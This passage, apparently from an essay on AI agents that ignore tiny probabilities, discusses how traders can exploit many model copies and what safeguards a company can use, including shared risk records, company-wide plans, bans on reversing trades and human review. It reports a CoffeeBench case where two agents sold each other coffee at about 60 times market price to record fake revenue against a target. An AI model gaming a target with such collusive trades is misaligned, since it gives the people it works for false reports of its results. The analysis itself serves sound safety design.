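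A trading simulation shows another source of loss. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents run competing coffee businesses. Given a revenue target of $20,000, two agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue, although they had only swapped coffee. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second business, it refused a similar proposal. The sales happened because the target rewarded revenue without economic substance, not because the agents ignored a small probability. But the result is a reason to be careful about relying on one copy of a model to stop another.

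Researchers could test directly whether a model ignores probabilities below some threshold. *Cattle Trade* (2026), a bargaining game for language models, records how often the models accept offers of different sizes. In a similar test, researchers could lower the probability of a prize step by step, increasing the prize to keep the offer's expected value fixed, and look for a point where the model suddenly stops accepting.

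### Safeguards

A shared record of accepted risk would address a scheme that offers the copies many small risks. Before accepting an offer, each copy would add the new risk to a running total and refuse if the total went above the threshold. Each copy would have to reserve its share of the total before accepting, because if 1,000 copies checked an empty record at the same moment, each could accept a 0.0005 chance of disaster, and together they would face a 39% chance of at least one disaster.

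The main drawback of a shared record is lost business. With our agent's threshold, all the copies together could accept only two such risks, so a hostile trader could use up the allowance with two offers and leave none for honest customers. The company could instead price each risk at its expected loss, such as $500 for a 0.0005 chance of losing $1 million, but then the copies would no longer be ignoring the risk. The record also links customers' dealings, which may compromise their privacy. It wouldn't stop the Independence pump unless it also tracked fees. The company could then notice a million payments for tickets the copies already held.

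The company could also choose one plan for all copies and judge it by its effects across every session, which helps with the Independence pump. Over a million sessions, the A tickets would win about 750 prizes of $1,000. That is too many for the company to ignore, so it wouldn't pay the trader to avoid the A tickets. The trader could reduce the probability of E to 1.5 in a billion per session, which would bring the combined chance of an A prize back below the threshold. But a tail discounter would then value the B tickets for all million sessions at only about five cents in total, so the trader could no longer collect $10,000.

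Choosing one plan for all copies also makes commitment less dangerous. A single copy may plan to keep the gamble with a 49% chance of losing $1 million, but a company that judged this plan across a million sessions would count the losses and reject it. However, the company has to predict the number of sessions and can plan only for offers it foresees. A single plan also imposes one attitude to risk on all customers, and a mistake in it affects every copy.

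A rule against reversing recent trades would stop the dean's circular trades and Pruss's deal, in which an agent that doesn't look ahead buys a contract and then pays to cancel it. The rule has to cover the company's whole account, since a trader could sell the contract to one copy and have another cancel it. It could also stop the trades by the coffee businesses, which sold and bought the same quantity of the same product. But it would block honest returns and corrections, and it wouldn't stop the Independence pump, in which the agent pays at the start and never reverses a trade.

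Human approval of unusual offers is most useful against large single losses, such as paying $999 to replace a ticket that is almost certainly sound. A spending limit of $1 per session would send that offer to a reviewer but let the one-cent fee through. If one session in 1,000 needed a five-minute review, a million sessions would also require about 83 hours of reviewers' time each day.

Reviewers who see one offer at a time can make the same mistake as the copies, just as drivers may judge seat belts by the risk of a single trip. Reviewers should therefore see how many copies have received the same offer and how much the company could lose if they all accept.
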